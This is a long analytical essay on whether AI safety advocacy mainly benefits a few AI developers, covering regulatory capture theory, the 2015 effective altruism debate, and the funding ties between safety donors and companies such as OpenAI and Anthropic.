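# The argument that AI safety advocacy enriches and empowers a small group of AI developers

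## What the critics claim and whom they accuse

Anthropic, an AI developer that has long presented itself as the cautious member of its industry, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The day before trading began, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and of lobbying for rules that served its own interests. Critics with very different politics had argued more broadly for years that people gain money, influence and protection from competition by warning that AI could end in catastrophe or promising that it will remake the world, and that a few AI developers gain the most.

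### The accused

The companies at issue are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models. Anthropic figures in most of the disputes because it grew out of the AI safety movement. This movement consists of researchers, donors, nonprofits and campaigners who believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and work to prevent it. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Many of its first staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Effective altruism was also an early funder of AI safety work.

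The critics repeatedly name two donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Both also invested early in Anthropic, and critics such as the software engineer Charles Wilcox (2026) put those investments near the centre of their case.

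Critics also make this charge against AI futurists, people who publicly predict that AI will soon transform the world, for good or ill. Some of them have no sympathy for the safety movement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, promised every child an "infinitely patient" AI tutor in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) and called the spread of AI a moral obligation. Hopeful and fearful predictions affect investors in similar ways, because both make the product sound immensely powerful.

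The safety movement is also divided. Some members work for or with frontier developers. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's justification for building a possibly dangerous technology. The company calls it a "calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the front. Others in the movement want the companies stopped. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Accusing "the safety movement" as a single interest therefore groups Anthropic's investors with people who want to shut down its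 main line of research.

### Motive, effect and selection

Critics tend to run three claims together. They rest on different premises, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

The motive claim is that advocates warn about AI because they benefit from doing so. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, made this claim in October 2025 when he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning scaring lawmakers into rules that suit the company. The claim holds only if the warning benefits the speaker, the speaker expects that benefit, and the speaker would have kept quiet or said something milder without it. Critics can often show the benefit easily, but to show that the speaker would have spoken differently without it, they need evidence such as private messages that contradict public ones, or warnings that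 come and go with the company's commercial needs.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accuses Anthropic's leaders of contradicting themselves. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), he says they warn the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction but boast to prospective investors that it is their competitive advantage. However, Anthropic made a similar boast publicly. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company's securities filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. Tegmark's evidence also bears more on recklessness than on insincerity, because a person can sincerely believe that a technology is both deadly and lucrative.

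The claim that developers advocate safety out of self-interest is weaker if they have acted in ways that lose them money or influence, or if they held the same beliefs before there was money in them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If they keep the pledge, personal enrichment looks like a poor explanation of their conduct, but a desire for influence could still explain it, because large gifts also bring influence. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one observer's impression, though even some hostile safety advocates concede the same.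 Proof of a selfish motive would justify discounting the developers' testimony, but it would not settle whether their warning is true.

The effect claim is that the advocacy brings money and power to a few developers, whatever the advocates intend. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe how this happens. Talk of extinction makes a company's product seem powerful, which helps it recruit staff and attract investors. It also draws lawmakers' attention towards hypothetical future systems and away from copyright, surveillance and underpaid labour. It can also encourage burdensome rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot. They conclude that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to.

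The claim assumes that the advocacy shifts money, staff, law or attention, that this shift favours a few developers over their rivals, and that those developers end up better off than they would have been without the warnings. Critics rarely attempt the last comparison, which is hard because the same warnings also bring protests, bills and lawsuits. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI. Useful evidence would therefore show who entered and left the market after a rule took effect, what compliance cost large and small firms, and which version of a bill the companies lobbied for. An exemption for small developers or a long record of the biggest firms fighting the rule would count against the claim.

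Drug regulation shows how the claim about effects can be true while the claim about motives is false. US law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large established firms bear the cost of this far more easily than small innovators. A doctor who has watched patients die of a badly tested medicine might campaign for the requirement while owning no drug shares and wanting only to prevent deaths. The large firms would still gain, and the rule may still be worth having.

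The selection claim is that funding determines which experts get jobs, platforms and access to government, which skews the apparent agreement among them even if every one is sincere. For the claim to hold, a few funders must pay for much of the field, their money must favour some conclusions or deter others, and there must be competent dissenters whom the public doesn't hear as a result. Grantees who admit to holding back would support the claim, while experts with independent salaries who reach the same conclusions, or funded groups that attack their funders' investments, would weaken it.

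The claim also has backers inside the movement. The Center for AI Safety, in *AISN #86*, its newsletter of November 2026, argued that safety organisations avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing future money or careers, and described the company's leadership as "roughly" the field's sole funder. That description is doubtful, because Coefficient Giving also funds safety groups, including Redwood Research, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The signatures on the Center's own campaign, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, are mixed evidence of the fear. The heads of several safety nonprofits signed, but many of the best-known signatories are senior or retired professors in other fields, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, whose careers hardly depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

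### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The critics' favourite term, regulatory capture, means regulation shaped by or for the firms it ought to restrain, often to keep competitors out. They trace the idea to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the paper that it never uses the phrase. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit". Because the state can coerce and firms cannot, an industry may ask it for cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products or fixed prices. Control of entry is usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation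 in 1938.

Stigler also ran a test using the weight limits that every American state imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. He compared the limits across 48 states and found them stricter where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The test matched rules to economic interests without examining anyone's sincerity, so it supports a claim about effects.

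Stigler thought the largest firms do not always win, because politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. He also acknowledged that some regulation plainly hurts the industry it covers. Even so, a contributor to ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's paper. Whether an AI law protects the leading developers, for instance by requiring a licence that start-ups cannot afford, depends on how legislators write it.

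Stigler said little about the idealists who campaign for a rule. Bruce Yandle explained their role in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist, he had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would get rid of them. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it out of conviction, while bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give the law a public justification and the bootleggers profit from it, and neither group needs to deceive or even meet the other.

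Andreessen applied the pair to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe in AI catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He also counted as a bootlegger anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic". This departs from Yandle, whose bootlegger profits from the law itself. A salaried researcher earns the same whether or not a law passes, so Andreessen infers their motive from their pay alone. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links it gives for people paid to attack AI. He found a report by researchers who already had posts at Stanford and had described many benefits as well as risks.

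Andreessen granted that attacking motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer on their merits. But by his own test, his claims should be discounted too. TIME reported that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Rules that burden start-ups would burden the companies it has invested in.

### What the critics want instead

Critics who accuse the same parties agree on little else. Guillaume Verdon, who advocates faster AI development and is better known as Beff Jezos, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as did Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign PauseAI US.

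Scholars who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers, object that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already injures. They want developers to answer for the systems now in use. Bristow and colleagues report that some also want safety researchers to admit that their warnings help the companies, whether or not the warnings are sound. Critics of corporate power hold similar views. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic's IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) discusses who gains from the listing, who carries the risk and how the public could share the wealth. The campaigners in Common Dreams' *Public Warning* want a wealth tax large enough to shrink billionaires' fortunes and thereby their political power. Like the other critics, Noah (2026) wants a larger role for government, and *There's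 a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* calls for AI regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design.

Defenders of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, mostly ask for less. Wilcox argues that Anthropic's business depends on closed and expensive models, which makes free ones its worst threat, and wants Congress to reject rules that entrench the best-connected companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are a fixed cost, easy for a large company and ruinous for a start-up, and names Meta as the competitor most exposed. Meta fits this argument poorly, since by the column's own figures it made over $60 billion in profit in a year and could easily afford audits. A rule would hurt Meta in particular only if it restricted the release of model weights.

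Investors and officials who oppose regulation focus most on the motives behind AI safety warnings. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning of catastrophe, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, as Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). Sacks says worried companies should slow down by themselves. "Go ahead," he told Anthropic and OpenAI in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, adding that they need neither an antitrust exemption nor an approval process that supersedes product liability. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), Andreessen and Casado favor leaving the future of AI to the free market.

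Safety advocates who distrust the companies think the danger is real, whereas Sacks treats the fear as a sales pitch. Among these advocates, Tegmark and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI accuse Anthropic of exploiting the danger while making it worse. The commentator Liron Shapira takes the same view in a debate that Albergotti describes. He grants that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but argues that this makes matters worse, because a company of worried people that builds AI anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". These critics want a halt or a slowdown that binds every developer, including Anthropic.

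## The 2015 charge that computer scientists chose a cause that suited them

Before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, critics accused people who worried about AI of serving their own interests. From July 31 to August 2, 2015, effective altruists met on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, for the Effective Altruism Global conference. Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to the movement, attended and came away worried. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he credited effective altruism with saving lives and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he described the movement as very white, very male and dominated by tech workers, and thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' "class position and interests".

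His main example was AI. He wrote that the movement had begun with global poverty but was turning to research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. He said computer science majors had "convinced each other" that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he called a panel on AI risk the "most hyped event" of the conference. The panellists were Elon Musk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

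The "rounding error" remark rests on Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵² people could live in the future if humanity spreads to other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers. If a $1,000 donation to MIRI cuts the chance of extinction by one part in 10¹⁷, it saves an expected 10³⁵ lives, far more than any malaria charity could save. Matthews objected that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. In a passage reproduced in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he imagined a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to prevent human extinction. Anyone who thinks there is even a minuscule chance that the wizard is honest would have to pay.

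Matthews also complained that the probabilities were "literally just made up". This matters for the charge of self-interest because someone who would enjoy AI research can pick a number that favours it, and nobody can prove the number wrong.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that even made-up numbers have to be believable. Matthews had suggested that the donation might cut the risk by a far smaller amount, which Alexander read as 10⁻⁶⁶. For comparison, Alexander estimated the odds that, in a given second, an AI researcher who had just won the lottery for the second time would be seized by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. After adding an unlikely election result, he got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure. He added that the AI risk movement seldom argues from tiny probabilities. Alexander rebuts the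 absurdly small number but does not provide the right one, so a donor still has to trust somebody's judgement.

### The replies from Carey and Wiblin

Ryan Carey, a fellow effective altruist, answered the charge of self-interest in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015). He complained that people who worry about AI "can't win", because critics call them uninformed if they are not computer scientists and self-promoting if they are. He said they were in fact a mixture of the two. Bostrom began as a philosopher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe. Russell was already an AI professor when he came to share the concern during a sabbatical.

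Russell is Carey's best example, because he had an established career in AI and did not need a new cause. Yudkowsky's case is less clear, since he gave up one ambition but founded an institute that depends on donations from people who share his fears.

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, published a longer reply that December, *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (Wiblin, 2015). He said that the first people to worry were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. He himself had been studying genetics and economics. He also said that computer scientists had been relatively hard to persuade. Open Philanthropy had the same impression, and when it began to look into the subject, it first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments.

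Wiblin also denied that the belief was flattering. Most people who worried about AI in the early days saw no clear solution and thought they were unqualified to look for one. Many became anxious and despondent. Nearly everyone he knew in the field had previously expected to do a lot of good in another cause, such as poverty or factory farming, so they did not need AI to feel useful.

This evidence comes from Wiblin's own acquaintances and describes the early days better than 2015. By then, as a commenter on Carey's post pointed out, the field had attracted millions of dollars from "eccentric billionaires", so a worried researcher could hope for a salary. People who despair can also have an inflated sense of their own importance. Wiblin noted that people throughout history have wrongly believed they were living at a decisive moment, and accepted that this bias might lead some to exaggerate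 the danger from AI.

Surveys of the movement give Matthews some support. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, 22.6% of men but only 9.3% of women named AI risk as a top priority. Rethink Priorities also found that members had most often studied computer science, followed by mathematics and philosophy. But global poverty was still the most popular single cause in 2018, three years after Matthews feared that AI was displacing it. Shortly before his article, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, found that 579 of 813 members supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk. The sample was not random, and many respondents were recruited through LessWrong, a website with a long-standing interest in AI, so the survey may well have overstated support for AI work. The conference Matthews attended did not represent the membership well, although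 it may have shown where the movement's leading figures were heading.

Money is a weak explanation for the choice. A commenter on Wiblin's post observed that the money in computer science was in business. Computer scientists who wanted profit and glory would have done better to believe in "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating part of the salary. Hurford and colleagues found that 214 members were pursuing that path and 166 were pursuing research of any kind. If self-interest biased the choice of AI, the attraction was probably absorbing work and the respect of friends. That kind of bias is real but hard to measure, and every cause has it, just as animal charities attract people who love animals.

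### Bias in the remedy

Another commenter suggested a more charitable reading of Matthews, in which computer scientists may be right that AI is dangerous but biased in thinking that the solution is more computer science. They could have concluded that the world needed lobbying, or a change in society's whole approach to AI. Wiblin's evidence about who first became worried does not answer this version of the charge, because people can be alarmed for good reasons and then prefer a remedy that uses their own skills.

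The same commenter answered that some people in the field were already doing other things, that people often do the most good in the area they know, and that AI safety may depend on technical research more than most causes do. Carey likewise mentioned efforts to brief politicians, rally researchers and forecast the technology. He also quoted Matthews, who had written that it was hard to think of ways to tackle the problem other than AI research, which might itself bring the catastrophe closer. This weakens the charge, because if an outsider with no stake in computer science could hardly think of another remedy, the computer scientists did not need a selfish reason to choose that one.

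### When a motive is relevant

Wiblin thought the charge would fail even if Matthews had his facts right. He asked readers to imagine that the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors. They would have nothing to gain, but nobody would find their worry more persuasive than that of computer scientists. Wiblin argued that a critic who dismisses the experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant has made his view "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement". He added that the people closest to a technology usually notice its dangers first, as physicists probably did with nuclear weapons.

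His argument works against someone who gives experts no weight, but a critic can listen to experts and still give some of them less weight than others. Whether that is fair depends on what the experts are offering.

A reader of Wiblin's post quoted the example of a senator who writes an article arguing for higher salaries for senators. Replying "Of course he would say that" does not refute him. If he publishes figures showing that low pay drives good candidates away, readers can check them. His salary has no bearing on whether the figures are correct, so it is a fallacy to reject them because of who he is, although his interest is a good reason to look for figures he left out. If he instead reports, from long experience, that talented colleagues are leaving over pay, readers have only his word and can reasonably ask what he stands to gain.

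The case for AI safety in 2015 included some claims that readers could assess for themselves and others that they had to take on trust. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out an argument that anyone could read and criticise. Matthews had read it and interviewed Bostrom the year before, and pointing to the computer science majors who supported the cause did not identify an error in the book. But most donors had neither the time nor the training to assess the argument, and even a careful reader could not calculate how much safer a donation to MIRI would make the world. Donors had to rely on people who wanted to do the research for that judgement, so Matthews was entitled to raise those people's interests.

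Safety advocates are also tempted to argue from their opponents' motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) set out to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of people who doubt the danger, but later acknowledge that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. They also deny that AI safety could be a significant "scheme" to collect money, because humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and the researchers lost their jobs. That is true, but the researchers might still prefer to keep their jobs.

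### How much an interested expert's word is worth

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some risk is serious, you cannot judge the evidence yourself, and an expert warns you about it. How much the warning should change your estimate depends on how often such an expert would warn if the risk were serious, and how often they would warn if it were not.

If 100 out of 1,000 risks of this kind are serious, a disinterested expert who warns about 60% of the serious ones and 10% of the others will give 60 justified warnings and 90 false alarms. Since 60 of the 150 warnings are right, a warning from this expert should raise your estimate of the chance that a risk is serious from 10% to 40%.

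If 100 of 1,000 possible risks are serious, any given risk has a 10% chance of being serious. In this example, an expert who profits from alarm warns of 80% of the serious risks and 60% of the others, which produces 80 justified warnings and 540 false alarms. A warning from that expert raises the probability that a risk is serious to only about 13%. An expert who loses money or standing by warning does so for 40% of the serious risks and 2% of the others, which produces 40 justified warnings and 18 false alarms. A warning from this second expert raises the probability to about 69%.

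| Expert | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Your estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Gains by warning | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

The ratio between the two rates determines how much a warning should change your estimate. It is 6 for the disinterested expert, about 1.3 for the one who gains and 20 for the one who loses, so people who give up money to warn deserve particular attention. The ratio also resolves Wiblin's puzzle about the chefs. They are disinterested but know nothing about the subject, so they would be about as likely to worry whether or not the danger was real. Their ratio is close to 1, and their worry leaves your estimate at about 10%. A warning from a salesman who would give it whatever the facts were also leaves your estimate unchanged.

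Self-interest therefore weakens a warning without turning it into evidence that the risk is unreal. The estimate would fall below 10% only if the expert were more likely to warn when there is no serious danger than when there is. A company might, for example, advertise a fanciful danger because it makes the product sound powerful, and keep quiet about a real one for fear of lawsuits. But a critic who wants to treat warnings as a sign of safety has to show that the company behaves like this, not just that it profits from alarm. One commenter on *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves* similarly wrote that when experts say the fate of the world depends on their own field, it does not indicate that they are wrong, but it is not strong evidence that they are right.

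The dispute is over whether computer scientists would have warned about AI regardless of the actual risk. If so, their warnings were weak evidence of danger. Their early reluctance to worry suggests that the profession was not so quick to raise the alarm. However, the people Matthews met had chosen to attend a conference where AI risk was a leading topic, so they were not a random sample of the profession.

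The number of experts who agree also matters, but only if they reached their views independently. Between six and seven interested experts who did so would carry as much weight as one disinterested expert, but if they had persuaded each other, they would carry little more weight than one of them. Matthews's phrase "convinced each other" is therefore a more serious criticism than his remark about their degrees. Rethink Priorities found that members who took part in the movement's online forums were more likely to put AI first. This could be because members copied each other, because they heard good arguments, or because the people who joined already cared about AI. The statistical models explained at most 17% of the variation in members' choices, which is too little to establish which explanation is right.

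### Matthews changes his mind

In April 2026, Matthews returned to the subject in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss AI. He had feared at the time that the movement was being "nerdsniped", slang for distracted by an irresistible puzzle. He now admitted that he had also been sceptical because mainstream computer scientists were not issuing joint warnings. So he had suspected the computer scientists who worried of serving themselves, and had taken the silence of the others as reassurance. It is consistent to trust a whole profession over a small circle of enthusiasts, but doing so left few people who could have changed his mind, much as Wiblin had complained.

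Matthews now has an interest of his own, because he works for one of the main donors behind AI safety. He joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in December 2025, according to its staff profile *Dylan Matthews*, though he works on economic growth and not on AI. That is a reason to give less weight to his statement that he now trusts the safety community "much, much more", but readers can check the forecasts he cites in the community's favour. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews put the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion.

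Accurate forecasts of AI's progress are only indirect evidence about its dangers, and they do not show that safety research reduces those dangers. A sceptic raised this objection in the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, arguing that AI companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers do not want a product nobody understands.

The people Matthews met in 2015 are better evidence about motive. Chris Olah was working on AI at Google, Amanda Askell was doing a doctorate in philosophy and Buck Shlegeris was a programmer at PayPal. Olah later co-founded Anthropic and Askell later shaped Claude's personality, but Anthropic shares cannot explain an interest in AI risk that came six years before the company. The shares could more easily have influenced what people who were worried about AI did next. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), henryaj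 points out that many effective altruists who feared AI took key roles at the companies speeding up its development, and that some helped invent the methods that made today's models possible. He concedes that others might have built the technology without them. But the belief that safety-minded people should build powerful AI themselves has made some of its adherents very rich, and it deserves more of the suspicion that Matthews directed at the research.

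## Safety donors who also financed AI companies

From about 2010, long before Anthropic existed, a handful of rich donors backed the belief that people worried about powerful AI should help build it. They funded both warnings about AI and companies developing it. Critics often treat this as proof that the safety movement and the industry share a single interest. The amounts and dates of the funding support this view for the early years, but much less after 2023, when far larger investors arrived.

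### From the Singularity Institute to OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, was previously called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" is a predicted moment when AI starts to improve itself and far surpasses human intelligence. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten it, but he now wants AI research paused indefinitely. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that the investor Peter Thiel became a major funder of the community around Yudkowsky, who strongly influenced Thiel's early AI investments. Yudkowsky also inspired one of the founders of DeepMind, a leading AI developer started in London in 2010, and helped connect the company with Thiel, who became one of its first backers.

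Jaan Tallinn also came to the subject through Yudkowsky. He was a sceptic until the two men talked for four hours at San Francisco airport in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Tallinn then supported MIRI's cause and also invested in DeepMind, where he joined the board. Google bought the company in 2014. Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning that a start-up which took his money would need less from investors indifferent to safety. In CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he says he invests in AI companies simply to be present and talk to the people there.

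Elon Musk, who had spoken on the AI risk panel that annoyed Dylan Matthews in August 2015, helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit later that year. Its other early supporters included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Hagey traces some of OpenAI's origins to conversations about DeepMind's progress between Thiel and Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive. If that is right, investments in DeepMind helped prompt the creation of a competitor within a few years.

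### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. OpenAI, which was building AI, got eight times as much as MIRI, which only studied AI's dangers.

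Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why it funded OpenAI. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what OpenAI would buy with the money. It thought that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within 20 years. If so, a leading laboratory would have far more influence on the outcome than a group devoted only to reducing risk. A board seat would let Karnofsky press for more safety research, and a leading laboratory's interest would make such research respectable and give worried researchers somewhere to work. OpenAI had originally asked only about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

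The page ends with a disclosure that critics have quoted ever since. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. The advisory role gets less attention than the engagement but matters more. Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers in concluding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations best suited to such a partnership, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI.

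Open Philanthropy benefited from the grant by gaining influence, and it made the grant partly on the advice of people who stood to gain a friendly board member. It disclosed its ties to them itself. The grant did not make Karnofsky or his funders rich, because a grant to a nonprofit carries no shares. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, she became president of Anthropic, and he joined the company in 2025.

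Outsiders would now find such ties harder to discover. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some had needlessly intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few online where the ties were already public or were important for understanding a grant. Privacy is a fair concern in a field where colleagues date and share houses, but those close relationships are also why the disclosures are useful.

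News 24's profile of Dustin Moskovitz, *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*, describes the $30 million as money to get OpenAI started, but OpenAI was already more than a year old. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had gone back to messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky said there was effectively no chance that OpenAI depended on the grant to start. The commenter thought that without it, other donors might have given more, or OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its profit-making arm before 2019.

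Another participant asked a better question: whether OpenAI, without the grant, would have achieved enough before its money ran out to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. Nobody can know, but the grant equaled 3% of Microsoft's later investment, and the reassuring answer relies partly on the memory of Karnofsky, who had recommended the grant. It seems more likely that the grant helped slightly than that it was decisive or made no difference.

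People close to the partnership judge its safety record to be poor. At the end of the three years, Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether its involvement was "tangibly helping OpenAI move towards becoming a positive force". Soon after that term ended, Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic with several colleagues.

### Anthropic's first investors

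Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor James McClave. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic's announcement lists him by name and does not mention the grantmaker. Either way, Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, owned part of Anthropic, whose president was married or about to be married to Open Philanthropy's best-known executive.

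Tallinn did not want a seat on Anthropic's board himself. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone who shared his worries. If safety was Tallinn's main concern, this was a sensible precaution, but an outsider who suspects that a small circle finances, advises and supervises itself would see it as another example of that.

The second round, in 2022, was much larger: Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. He was the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the most famous effective altruist to have got rich in order to give money away. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX's share was $500 million, according to ABI, a bankruptcy organisation that followed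 the later court case. That is about 70% of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankrupt company still held about 7.8% of Anthropic. A Delaware judge let it sell the shares in February 2024, after it reached a compromise with a group of customers who had objected. The proceeds went towards repaying the people whose money Bankman-Fried had taken, so effective altruism gained nothing from its largest investment in an AI company. Two years later, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Cryptoast's *FTX passe à côté de l’investissement de la décennie en loupant un x60* calculates that an 8% stake would then have been worth 60 times its cost, but adds that FTX could hardly have kept 8%, because each new funding round shrinks earlier investors' shares.

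Tallinn kept his shares. According to CzechCrunch, Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million in Anthropic over the two rounds and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion, roughly 260 times as much, at the price set for the stock market listing. Anthropic's valuation grew far more, from $623 million in the first round, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), to about $1.5 trillion at the listing. PitchBook, a data company, gives a lower valuation of $461 million for 2021. Tallinn's stake grew less mostly because of dilution, which he mentioned to Äripäev, and the higher price he paid in the second round. He now owns about 1.15% of Anthropic and cannot sell yet, because early shareholders must wait some months after a listing.

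Tallinn's fear of AI dates from 2009, twelve years before he could buy a share in Anthropic, which suggests that he did not back the company for the money. NDTV Profit reports that people familiar with the investment told CNBC he had not expected it to be profitable. Such sources are often the investor's friends, so the dates are better evidence. Tallinn has also called for governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train new models. A cap would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone, so he would not ask for one if he were only protecting his stake.

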